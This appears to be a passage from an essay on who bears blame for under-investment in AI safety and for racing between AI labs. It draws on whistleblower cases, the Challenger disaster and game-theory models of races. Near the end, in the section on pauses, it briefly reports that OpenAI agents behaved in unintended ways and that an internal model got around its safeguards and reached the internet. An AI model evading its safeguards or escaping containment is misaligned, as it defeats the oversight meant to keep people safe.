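Saunders worked for three years at OpenAI on how to control AI systems more capable than people. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he compares himself with the physicists who built the atomic bomb. Joseph Rotblat left the project once it was clear that Germany would not get the bomb. Leo Szilárd stayed and organised a petition asking President Truman to offer Japan terms before using the bomb, but it never reached him.

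Saunders first tried to change OpenAI from inside. He proposed ideas to people in power and felt ignored, but he also had a success. OpenAI's draft policy on dangerous capabilities left open whether systems at the highest level of risk would be released. After Saunders and several others objected, OpenAI committed to releasing no system rated "High" or "Critical" unless it could reduce the risk. He remained uneasy because the chief executive could overrule the safety advisers. He eventually resigned, and later reported that many, perhaps all, of the people who had spoken up in that discussion had also left.

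Albert Hirschman described this danger in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). The people who care most about quality are often the first to leave an organisation that is getting worse, so it loses those who would have complained the loudest. This is a real reason to stay, but it gets stronger as the organisation gets worse, so someone who relies on it alone will never find a reason to leave. She needs to decide in advance what would make her go, and to check now and then whether she has changed anything.

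Saunders lists signs that it may be time to leave, such as being kept uninformed, having no access to power and seeing that nobody corrects bad decisions. He thinks leaving is then the safest default. A member who knows little and has no power is less to blame for what the company decides, but for the same reasons she can't easily claim that she is staying in order to have influence.

Jacob Coxon resigned publicly in September 2026 after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were racing to get there first, believing that no rival would be as responsible. He urged other researchers to call for different conditions rather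 than carry on quietly on the grounds that "it's happening anyway".

Two senior colleagues who still worked at Anthropic supported parts of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for making superintelligent systems safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team, wrote in a personal capacity that the most senior employees were the most concerned, and that researchers had no reliable way to align these systems.

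Neither man could later say that he didn't know. They could defend staying by arguing that their research makes the systems safer and that they have told the public the truth about the danger. That defence is reasonable if the research helps, and outsiders can partly check it. It doesn't cover a colleague who privately agrees with them, spends his days making models more capable and says nothing. Coxon's resignation also shows that leaving can give a person some influence, since it prompted two insiders to confirm his claims in public.

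### What staff can safely say

How much we can expect of dissenters depends on what happens to them. OpenAI used to give departing employees agreements that forbade them to criticise the company. Saunders writes that anyone who broke one could lose vested equity (shares already earned) worth millions of dollars, and that the company kept the agreements secret from current staff. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed them in Vox in May 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that spring, had refused to sign, although he expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth as a result. After the disclosure, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity, and it released most former employees from the ban.

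Few people would blame someone for not giving up 85% of her family's wealth to criticise a former employer. But somebody decided to use the agreements. Saunders points out that the company could have fired a dissenting safety adviser and then used such an agreement to stop him from telling the public or the government why.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Saunders, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies not to enforce bans on criticism about risks, to set up a way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation anonymously, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who go public after other routes have failed. They noted that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them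 were not yet regulated.

California has since closed part of this gap. Saunders had supported an earlier bill, SB 1047, partly because it would have protected employees who reported serious dangers even if the company had broken no law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but in September 2025 he signed a narrower bill, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It protects certain employees of the developers of the most advanced models who reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Broadly, this means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. In the European Union, whistleblower protection was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026.

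The Californian protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not to newspapers. If the example laboratory were in California and large enough for the law to apply, its safety team would probably qualify, but most of the 200 engineers would not. A member of the safety team who reasonably believed that the release posed such a danger would therefore have a weaker excuse for silence than in 2024.

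No law removes the financial incentive to stay until equity vests. NDTV reported in September 2026 that Coxon had left before his equity vested, and Anthropic was then preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Losing a possible fortune is a real cost, but it is a weaker excuse for staying than losing the income one lives on. An engineer who is already rich can't fairly claim that wanting more money left her no choice.

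### Refusing together

Staff have occasionally changed a company's decision by acting together. In 2018 Google employees learned that the company was helping the US Defense Department analyse drone footage in Project Maven. About 4,000 of them, less than 5% of the workforce, signed a letter asking the chief executive to cancel the work, and about a dozen resigned. That June Google said it would not renew the contract, and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. But the Defense Department continued the programme with other contractors, and Google dropped its weapons pledge in 2025.

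The second case was larger and much faster. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Within five days he had an agreement to return, and all but one of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

These employees were not refusing over safety, and Saunders considers the episode a failure of the company's governance. They also risked little because Microsoft had offered them jobs, and many stood to gain from a planned share sale that the crisis had put in doubt. Engineers who refused to finish a model until someone had run the missing tests could not expect such an offer. Even so, OpenAI's staff would find it hard to argue after 2023 that employees can't stop the company from doing something. They can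 argue only that too few of their colleagues would join them, and they can test this by asking, as did the more than 1,300 employees of AI companies who signed a letter in July 2026.

### From blame to excuse

Suppose two of the laboratory's engineers said nothing before the vote. The first is excused, because she had seen only reports that the tests were going well and her work gave her no reason to doubt them. The second had noticed that the reports stopped mentioning one group of tests. He didn't know that anything was wrong, but he could have asked the safety team in a two-line message. He is to blame for not asking, though less than the committee, whose job was to know. If his manager had punished the last person who asked, the manager would bear most of the blame for his silence.

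Suppose he did ask, and learned that the tests were missing. He can no longer plead ignorance, so what he does next matters more. If he tells someone with the authority to delay the release, and has reason to think she will take it seriously, he has probably done enough for the moment. If she ignores him, he should look for another route that doesn't require too great a sacrifice, such as going to a director or a group of colleagues.

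If a member stays after a release to press for better testing, we can later ask what he pressed for and whether he kept to any limit he had set himself. If he leaves, it matters whether he told anyone what he knew. An engineer who resigns quietly because she can't afford a dispute may be blameless, but one who could safely have warned the board before leaving, and didn't bother, is to blame for that.

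## Who answers for under-investment in safety within one organisation

The example laboratory's board gave safety work 5% of the company's computing power, although the safety team had asked for 15%. The laboratory's committee later voted on a model with a third of its safety tests missing. With three times the computing power, the safety team might have finished the tests in time. Before we can blame anyone for under-investment, we have to know whether 5% was too little, and that depends on what we compare it with.

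### Too little by what standard?

One possible standard for under-investment is the organisation's own promise. If the chief executive publicly promised 10% of its resources to safety work, she can't claim she didn't know the figure, because she chose it. But a promise may have little to do with what safety requires. By this standard, a company that promised 20% and gave 10% would fail, while one that promised nothing and gave 2% would pass.

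The safety staff's request is a better guide to the need, because they know the work best. But most heads of department think their department should be bigger, and directors learn to discount what they ask for. The team may not have needed 15%, but its request is a reason for the directors to find out what the team would have to leave undone with less.

An outside rule has the advantage that the company did not write it. If the law had required 4%, the board would have complied, and anyone who thought 4% too low would have to complain to the lawmakers.

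The last standard is the point where more spending on safety would cost more than the harm it prevents. Suppose the expected harm from the model is $400 million when the company uses 5% of its computers for safety. Each additional 5 percentage points halves that harm and costs the company $60 million in delayed products. Going from 5% to 10% prevents $200 million of harm, and going from 10% to 15% prevents another $100 million. The next step would prevent only $50 million, so the company should stop at 15%. But if the expected harm at every level is a quarter as large, going from 5% to 10% prevents only $50 million, and the board was right to stop at 5%.

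| Standard (figures invented) | Share required | Who has failed if safety gets 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive's public promise | 10% | The chief executive, and any directors who approved the promise |
| The safety team's request | 15% | The board, unless it had a good reason to refuse |
| A legal minimum | 4% | Nobody at the company |
| Costs and harms, higher estimate | 15% | The board, if it should have accepted the estimate |
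| Costs and harms, lower estimate | 5% | Nobody |

The calculation also depends on whose losses we count. If the company would have to pay for only a quarter of the harm, directors who think only about its finances will stop at 5%, even if they accept the higher estimate. Ford's officials made a similar calculation about the Pinto, a car with a dangerous design flaw, but this did not make their decision to produce it acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, recounts that they valued a human life at $200,000, found that a redesign would cost far more than the accidents, and went ahead with production.

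The fourth standard comes closest to what matters, but nobody can apply it precisely to a new technology. A range may be enough to assign blame. If every estimate a careful director could accept lies between 8% and 20%, then 5% is too little, and the directors can't defend it by citing experts' disagreement about the exact figure.

### When a failure to act counts

Underfunding consists mostly of things people don't do. The board members acted when they voted to spend 5% on safety, but critics would object to the ten percentage points they withheld. Nobody made up the difference afterwards. That includes the chief executive, but it also includes people who had no say in the budget, so this omission alone doesn't single out the chief executive.

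In a standard example of this difficulty from the philosophy of causation, a man promises to water his neighbour's plants but forgets, and they die. They would also have lived if the Queen had watered them, yet nobody thinks she killed them. The man's omission counts against him because, unlike the Queen, he had a duty to water them. Likewise, we can blame someone for the laboratory's shortfall only if she had a duty to do something about it, could have done so, and knew or should have known that it was necessary.

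The people who can change a company's rules have caretaker responsibility for those rules, so they may be to blame if safety budgets are nobody's job. Leaving the job unassigned may therefore not let everyone in the company avoid blame.

Omissions can also overdetermine an outcome. Suppose the company buys more computers, and the safety team can have some of them only if both the chief executive and the finance director sign a form. Neither signs, and each can truthfully say that her signature alone would have achieved nothing. Under the NESS test both omissions are causes, because either missing signature was enough to stop the transfer. If both had a duty to sign, both are to blame.

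### The night before the *Challenger* launch

The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* is the best-studied case of an organisation neglecting a known danger. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident heard testimony about the evening before the launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had learned that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F. The coldest O-ring seals on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and soot had blown past a seal on that flight. On a conference call with NASA, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching with O-rings colder than 53°F.

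George Hardy, a senior official at the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, disputed the engineers' reasoning. Thiokol's staff then left the call for half an hour to talk among themselves. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided to recommend a launch, and Thiokol's staff rejoined the call to say so.

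Lund later explained that Thiokol normally had to prove its boosters were ready, but that night its staff had tried to prove the boosters would fail and couldn't. "I should have detected that," he told the Commission.

None of the four most senior officials the Commission asked, including the launch director, had known that Thiokol had objected. For six flights in a row, Mulloy had also waived a formal launch restriction imposed because of the O-rings. The officials above him had not known that the restriction existed. The Commission found that Thiokol's managers had changed their recommendation to accommodate a major customer, and that managers at the NASA centre tended to keep serious problems to themselves. It also described how, over years, managers at both organisations failed to recognise the problem with the joint, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk.

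### Vaughan's account

Vaughan expected her study to find "amoral, calculating managers", as she told Columbia Magazine in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She changed her mind after reading NASA's documents, which showed that the actions the Commission had considered violations followed NASA's rules. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she argues that the disaster was a mistake rather than misconduct.

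Her explanation is the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people gradually accept what they would once have treated as a warning. Some boosters came back from flights with damaged seals. Each time, the engineers treated the damage as a new risk, found a cause specific to that flight, ran tests and concluded that the joint could tolerate it. They then judged the next damage by this looser standard. Most flights came back with undamaged seals, so there was no obvious pattern. Stopping the flights long enough to understand the joint would have disrupted the schedule and the budget.

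People outside the group could not easily correct it. The shuttle had 60 million parts, and senior reviewers could question only what the engineers showed them. Even on the night before the launch, according to Vaughan, all but one of Thiokol's engineers expected more damage to the boosters but not a catastrophe. The one who feared a catastrophe said nothing on the call because he did not think it was his place.

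Vaughan's claim that nobody broke a rule is open to some dispute. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, testified that NASA had reviewed the joint the previous summer without going through his office, which he thought was against the documented procedure. But even if she is right, that shows only that people weren't knowingly cheating, and they may still have taken too little care.

Mulloy is the clearest example. He telephoned Aldrich at about 11.30 that night to discuss bad weather in the area where ships would recover the boosters, but did not mention the argument about the O-rings. When the Commission's chairman asked him why, he said it was a matter for his own level of management, which had settled it. Another commissioner told him that if he had just spent two hours arguing about whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he would at least tell the pilot. Mulloy replied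 that his own manager had been in the discussion, and that he had told the director of his NASA centre about it the next morning. Neither the manager nor the director passed the objection on to Aldrich. But Mulloy had spoken to Aldrich himself, and someone who gave enough weight to seven lives would have mentioned the objection, whatever the rules required.

It also seems fair to blame the Thiokol managers, though less than if they had expected a disaster. Mason testified that they had discussed tests in which O-rings sealed even with large pieces cut out of them. The tests were a reason to question the engineers' conclusion, but not a reason to make the engineers prove that the boosters would fail.

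Boisjoly is harder to fault. Hardy recalled that when Thiokol came back on the call, NASA's shuttle projects manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. An objection then might well have stopped the launch, since the people at NASA did not know that the engineers were still opposed. But Boisjoly had already argued against launching to both NASA and his own managers, and contradicting those managers in front of their customer would have been a lot to ask of him.

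Blame is much less certain for the years of small steps. Each analysis looked competent to the people who did it. After the accident, two investigators compared temperature with damage across all the launches and found a clear link. The engineers had the same data but never made that comparison. We can blame someone for not making it if her job was to look at all the launches together, or if she should have given someone that job.

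Vaughan writes that people must still be held responsible for the social harm they cause, but warns that punishing them leaves their successors under the same pressures. She traces these pressures to political bargains that NASA's leaders made with Congress and the White House, and suggests that regulators require top administrators to match an organisation's goals to its resources.

This also lets us judge the laboratory's board without settling the right percentage. The company had planned a set of tests, and 5% of its computers was evidently not enough to finish them by the release date. The board could have provided more computers or a later date. If it knew that the tests couldn't be finished in time, it can't defend itself by saying that 5% is normal.

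The release committee could also gradually come to accept more missing tests. Suppose it released one model with 5% of the tests missing, the next with 15% and the latest with a third of them missing, and the first two models caused no harm. Each decision would look like a modest change from the one before. A member who had served throughout should have noticed how much the committee's standard had slipped.

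### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team, called Superalignment, to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received anything close to this. He relied on half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the team's work, who said that the company's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for more processors. OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment.

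The team had about 25 members when the company disbanded it in May 2024, after both of its leaders had resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that it had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) covers a later investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to Tech Brew, they reported in the New Yorker that the team had received only about 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, on the oldest hardware.

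Even this promise was not a clear standard. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or a little at first and most at the end. The promise also referred to the computing power the company had in July 2023. If that power later tripled, the promised amount would be less than 7% of the new total. If most of the 20% was due in the fourth year, the company had not yet broken its promise when it disbanded the team after ten months.

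That last reading is implausible, since few people would have been impressed by a promise to start later. The people who made the promise should have explained how anyone could check whether they kept it. They also had a duty to make sure the budget allowed for it, or to announce that they had changed their minds. If the reports are accurate, they did neither.

The executives who turned down particular requests are harder to judge. Kahn's sources said the vice president of research, Bob McGrew, told the team about the refusals, and that others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. Neither replied to Kahn. The person who passes on a refusal may not have made the decision, and whoever did may have been dividing up a budget that was already too small. The sources also said the team lost its only influential advocate when its other leader, Ilya Sutskever,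 stopped working at the company after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman. One source said the shortage had begun well before that. In either case, whether a public promise was kept should not have depended on one man's influence.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the company's approach differently. They thanked Leike and said that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model, with more emphasis on testing the models then in development. The company said it had moved the team's researchers into its wider research arm, as Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. This may help safety researchers influence ordinary products, but it makes the company's spending on safety harder to work out.

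The company's own more recent evidence is vague. Altman told the New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", according to Tech Brew, which also found the answer vague. Any laboratory that reports its own safety spending has to decide what to include. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests makes it both safer and easier to sell. If one company counts this work and reports spending 15% on safety, while another leaves it out and reports 5%, the second may be spending more on the tests that matter.

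Staff numbers raise similar problems. Fortune (2024) named eight people, including the cofounder John Schulman, who left OpenAI after the resignations that May. Departures like these may show that researchers had lost confidence in the company, but they don't show how many new hires replaced them.

### From the board to the engineers

The laboratory's directors are the people most likely to be at fault for the underfunding, because they voted for it and the budget was their job. A director who voted for 5% without asking what the safety team would have to give up was careless. One who asked, heard good reasons to think that 5% would cover the essential tests, and agreed to look again before the release may be blameless, even if she turned out to be wrong. Pressure from rivals might explain why the careless director wanted to spend less on safety, but not why she didn't ask what the safety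 team would lose.

Some boards have stricter duties than this. OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose board had to put the safety of humanity before the company's success, according to a passage from the New Yorker in beSpacific's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*. A director with that duty can't defend a small safety budget merely by saying it was good for business.

Under the account based on positions, the chief executive has to tell the directors when the budget won't cover the planned tests, because she sees the company every day and they don't. She is to blame if she lets them believe it will. If she tells them plainly and they refuse to increase the budget, most of the blame is theirs, but she still has to decide whether to keep the release date.

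A committee member such as A did not set the budget, so he isn't to blame for the underfunding, but he is to blame for voting to release a model that was undertested as a result. The committee could have waited, so the shortage of computers need not have put the public at risk. On the causal account, his yes vote helped to turn that shortage into a public danger. It also hid the problem from the directors, who would have had to reconsider the budget if the committee had refused to release models with tests missing.

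The safety lead, by contrast, knew what was necessary but couldn't provide it. Her job was to use the 5% well and to tell the board which tests it would not cover, since a request for "15%" with no explanation is easy to cut. If she did explain, she is not to blame for the shortfall. If she needed only 8% and asked for 15% expecting the board to halve it, she bears a little of the blame, because inflated requests give directors a reason not to believe the next one.

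Most of the engineers had no duty to set or check the safety budget, so their failure to change it doesn't count against them. Kutz's complicity principle connects them with the release, but it would be harsh to blame them for a budget they never saw. A team leader is an exception if she knew that the safety team was short of computers and exaggerated her own team's needs to get them. Young's model supports a modest duty for the other engineers to help improve things now. When Leike resigned from OpenAI, he similarly told its employees that he was counting on them to change the company's culture (Goldman 2024), but he did not accuse them of having caused the problem.

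### When nobody answers for the shortfall

Sometimes we can't blame anyone because competent people disagree about how much investment in safety is enough. If careful estimates for the laboratory ran from 4% to 20%, a director who chose 5% after a proper inquiry did nothing wrong, even if the safety team was right. The board can make later decisions easier to judge by agreeing beforehand which tests a model must pass and what it will do if the money runs out.

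In other cases nobody sees the whole budget. Aldrich testified that NASA had paid for new booster parts, to test different designs of the joint, without the money passing through his office. He said he would have known that something was going on if he had been responsible for that budget. Similarly, the laboratory's board might divide up the computers while one manager hires the safety staff and another decides how long they have for testing. Each might make a small and reasonable cut, and together the cuts might leave the team unable to do its job. The chief executive should normally notice this. But if each manager told her, with good reason, that the team could cope, there may be nobody to blame the first time it happens.

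A shortfall may also become visible only after the harm. Suppose the laboratory's model fails in a way that no researcher thought to test for. With more computers, the safety team might have found the fault by luck, but that doesn't show that the directors should have provided them. The *Challenger* engineers can't rely on this excuse so easily, because they already had records linking cold weather to damaged seals. The laboratory's directors couldn't rely on it a second time either if they learned about the fault and left the next model's safety budget unchanged.

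## Who answers for acceleration among competing organisations

The example laboratory's directors voted on its safety budget, but nobody voted for the industry to test less. People at all three companies could say they were only keeping up with the others.

Appealing to group agents does not help here, because the three companies are only a diffuse group. To affect the result, an employee has to influence her own company, which then has to influence its rivals. Suppose an engineer's objection has a 1 in 50 chance of persuading the release committee to wait, and a delay has a 1 in 10 chance of leading a rival to restore its full tests. Her chance of slowing the rival is then 1 in 500. The rival might also see the delay as an opportunity and hurry even more.

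### A reluctant race and a willing race

Suppose the leaders of the laboratory and one rival each choose between pacing (running every planned test) and racing (cutting tests to release sooner). The invented numbers below show how much each company's leaders like each result, given everything they care about. They don't measure the danger to the public. The laboratory's number comes first in each cell.

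| Reluctant race | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory paces | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Laboratory races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. If the rival's leaders pace, the laboratory's leaders get 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If the rival's leaders race, the laboratory's leaders get 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. Racing is better for the laboratory's leaders either way, and the same is true for the rival's leaders. Both groups therefore race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would have got if both had paced.

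| Willing race | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory paces | 2, 2 | 0, 4 |
| Laboratory races | 4, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both companies race here too, but their leaders are happy with the result. They get 3 each, and would have got only 2 each by pacing together.

An outsider would see the same conduct in both races. They could tell the races apart only if someone proposed a binding agreement to limit the pace, which the leaders of both companies would sign in the reluctant race and refuse in the willing one.

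In the reluctant race, a leader has some excuse for not stopping alone, because she would fall from 1 to 0 and the rival might carry on. That excuse is stronger if the lost point stands for bankruptcy. She has far less excuse for refusing an agreement that binds both companies, because she would gain from it and the public would be safer. If she could easily have proposed one and never did, she may be to blame for that too.

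She may doubt that the rival company's leader would keep the agreement. If she paces as agreed and the other leader does so with probability *q*, she can expect 3*q*, compared with 1 without an agreement. So the agreement is worth trying if she thinks *q* is above 1/3. Each leader would still be tempted to cheat, since one who secretly races while the other paces gets 4. A penalty of more than one point for racing would remove the temptation, so leaders who race reluctantly have a reason to support a law that would impose one on them.

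Leaders in a willing race can't blame the competition, because they would turn down a joint slowdown if someone offered it. They would lose three points by stopping alone, more than a reluctant racer would, but this hardly excuses them. They have to answer for wanting the race. They are to blame for that if they gave the public's safety too little weight, but may not be if they took care over the facts and sincerely concluded that faster progress would save more lives than it endangered.

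In both tables, a leader would race even if her rival paced. Leaders often say that they race only because their rivals do, which doesn't quite fit either table. It would fit the reluctant race if racing alone were worth only 2 to her instead of 4. She would then pace if she was confident that her rival would too, and race if she wasn't. Reliable information about each other's testing may be enough for such leaders, without a penalty.

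### Karnofsky's claim

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, thinks most of the AI industry is racing willingly, rather than only to keep up. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2025, he said that too many of the people involved don't want to slow down, don't believe in the risks, or perhaps don't care about them. He expected Anthropic's rivals to be delighted if it withdrew, because they would have a better chance of winning and could recruit more easily. He thought progress would slow only slightly even if everyone in the world who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies.

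There is some evidence that such people exist. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, quotes a senior employee at an AI start-up who thought there was a 50% chance that AI would end life as we know it. When asked how he could keep building it, he said that in the meantime he got to have "a nice house and car".

Karnofsky uses his claim to defend working for a company in the race. He accepts that racing would be wrong if it were like littering, where the world would be better off if everyone who thinks as you do held back. But he sees very little connection between his decision to leave the race and anyone else's. He also told Wiblin that he isn't neutral, since he works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

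His description implies a mixed case. He would like AI to progress more slowly, as a reluctant racer would, but he thinks most of his rivals are willing racers. If a reluctant leader and a willing leader both race, the reluctant one gets 1 and the willing one gets 3. The willing leader would get only 2 from an agreement to pace, so he refuses it. The reluctant leader is then responsible only for what his own company does, and the willing leader is responsible for the refusal. But we can't know that this is the situation until somebody makes a serious offer, and the belief that rivals would refuse is convenient for anyone who would rather not slow down.

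### What the leaders said

In 2026 it became easier to argue that the participants in the AI race are reluctant. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked to White House officials about the need to slow AI development, which he thought was "in everyone's interest". On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) reported that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace.

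The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* collects the replies. Altman agreed with Amodei and promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, which was one of Amodei's proposals. Elon Musk, who runs a competing company, wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed that the pace should be slower. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

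These statements are good evidence of what the leaders knew. After September, those who had endorsed a slower pace could hardly claim not to know that their rivals might be interested in one. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei also knew of the danger, since all three had signed a 2023 statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

The statements are weaker evidence of what the leaders want. In both tables, a company that races does best if its rival paces, so even a company that wants to race has a reason to praise restraint. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's later plan for regulation "regulatory capture", meaning rules that big companies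 can afford to follow but start-ups can't.

But leaders who want every company to slow down, including their own, are still racing reluctantly, even if their motive is selfish. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, has argued that a slower pace would benefit AI companies financially because each new model costs so much more than the last. If he is right, their leaders have less excuse for failing to agree on a slower pace, since they wouldn't even have to give up money.

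### Promises to pause

Leaders reveal more about their preferences when they give something up or bind themselves. Anthropic's leaders used to promise that they would pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), they dropped this promise in February and would no longer pause if the company lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

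Anthropic's leaders understandably wanted a condition, because leaders who promise to pause whatever their rivals do may end up with the lone pacer's 0. But this condition works badly if every company adopts it. In a close race nobody has a significant lead, so nobody pauses. If each company's leaders instead promised to pause as soon as their main rivals did, and let outsiders check, they could all stop together without any of them risking pausing alone.

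Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic later argued for something closer to this. According to DigiconAsia, they wrote in June that a meaningful pause would require several major laboratories in different countries to be run under common rules, and admitted that this would be extremely difficult to arrange.

Companies have paused work for short periods on their own. After some of its AI agents behaved in unintended ways, OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, for just over two weeks. In September it paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models because an internal model had got around its safeguards and reached the internet. OpenAI said this pause hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

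On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone its next model's pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. It would also wait 14 days after training a leading model before using it in research to make later models more capable. He said no incident had prompted the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the lost time, and that Amodei would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with security by January.

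These pauses weaken but don't refute the excuse that no company can slow down alone. A few weeks may be much less than safety requires, and we don't know whether rivals used the time to get ahead. OpenAI was also reacting to its own failures, so we can learn little from its pauses about what it would give up to slow the whole industry. But a chief executive who has stopped for six weeks can't say that every delay is impossible, and to justify not stopping for twelve, he needs a reason specific to the longer delay.

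Amodei also wants Congress to act. He suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one, and wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. But according to a longer Chinese version of the UA.News article, they didn't explain what the government should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. People who race reluctantly have a reason to want penalties, so Amodei's proposal is better evidence of reluctance than Altman and Brockman's. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, noted in early December that the calls for a slowdown had produced no new laws.

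### When conscience makes things worse

The race might not slow down if more conscientious people ran the companies. The economist Kaushik Basu has constructed games in which more conscientious players don't bring about a better outcome. In one of them, Greta's Dilemma (Basu 2021, *Conventions, Morals and Strategy*), two well-off people each choose a business, and their choices affect a poor future generation.

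| First player | Second player | Their earnings | Future generation's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | Coal mining | $100, $101 | $2 |
| Agriculture | Dairy farming | $100, $100 | $8 |
| Brick kilns | Coal mining | $101, $100 | $0 |
| Brick kilns | Dairy farming | $101, $101 | $4 |

If both players are selfish, the first chooses brick kilns, which always pay him a dollar more than agriculture. The second then does best with dairy farming, and the future generation gets $4. If the first player instead values the future generation's earnings as much as his own, agriculture becomes better for him whatever the second player does. The second player, who is still selfish, then earns more from coal mining, and the future generation gets $2 instead of $4.

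Basu doesn't blame the first player. If we call any result under $3 bad, the first player could not have prevented a bad result once the second had chosen coal, but the second could have by choosing dairy farming. This seems right, and it applies to a laboratory whose rival responds to its caution by cutting tests. The rival's leaders are to blame for the cuts. The cautious laboratory's leader should still consider how the rival is likely to react, but she needs evidence for her prediction before using it as a reason to race.

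Making both players moral would have solved the problem, because the second would then have chosen dairy farming and the future generation would have got $8. Mohanty and Roy (2024), in *Individual versus group morality*, extend the game to a large population in which people meet at random in pairs and can tell whether the other is moral. If a fraction *m* of the population is moral, the future generation gets 6*m*² − 2*m* + 4 dollars on average. In this example, a small moral minority therefore leaves the future generation slightly worse off than if nobody were moral. The average falls from $4 when nobody is moral to about $3.83 when a sixth of the population is, then returns to $4 at a third and reaches $8 when everyone is moral.

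Mohanty and Roy also show that in some other games the harm occurs only because players don't know each other's morals. Very enthusiastic moral players choose the generous option without knowing whether their partner will do the same. Conscientious leaders therefore have a reason to say openly what they would do if others joined them, which is similar to Björnsson's duty to signal goodwill.

In *The Samaritan's Curse* (2020), Basu describes a game in which both players become moral and a poor bystander ends up worse off. Each player chooses A, B or C. When they are selfish, both choose B, earning $104 each, and the bystander gets $6. A player who begins to care about the bystander sees that switching to C would cost her only $2 and raise the bystander's earnings to $10. But the other player reasons the same way, and when both switch, the bystander gets only $4, though he would have got $20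 if both had chosen A. Something similar could happen if two groups of careful researchers each founded an AI company so that careful people would lead the field. The two companies might end up racing each other, even though one such company alone might make the industry safer.

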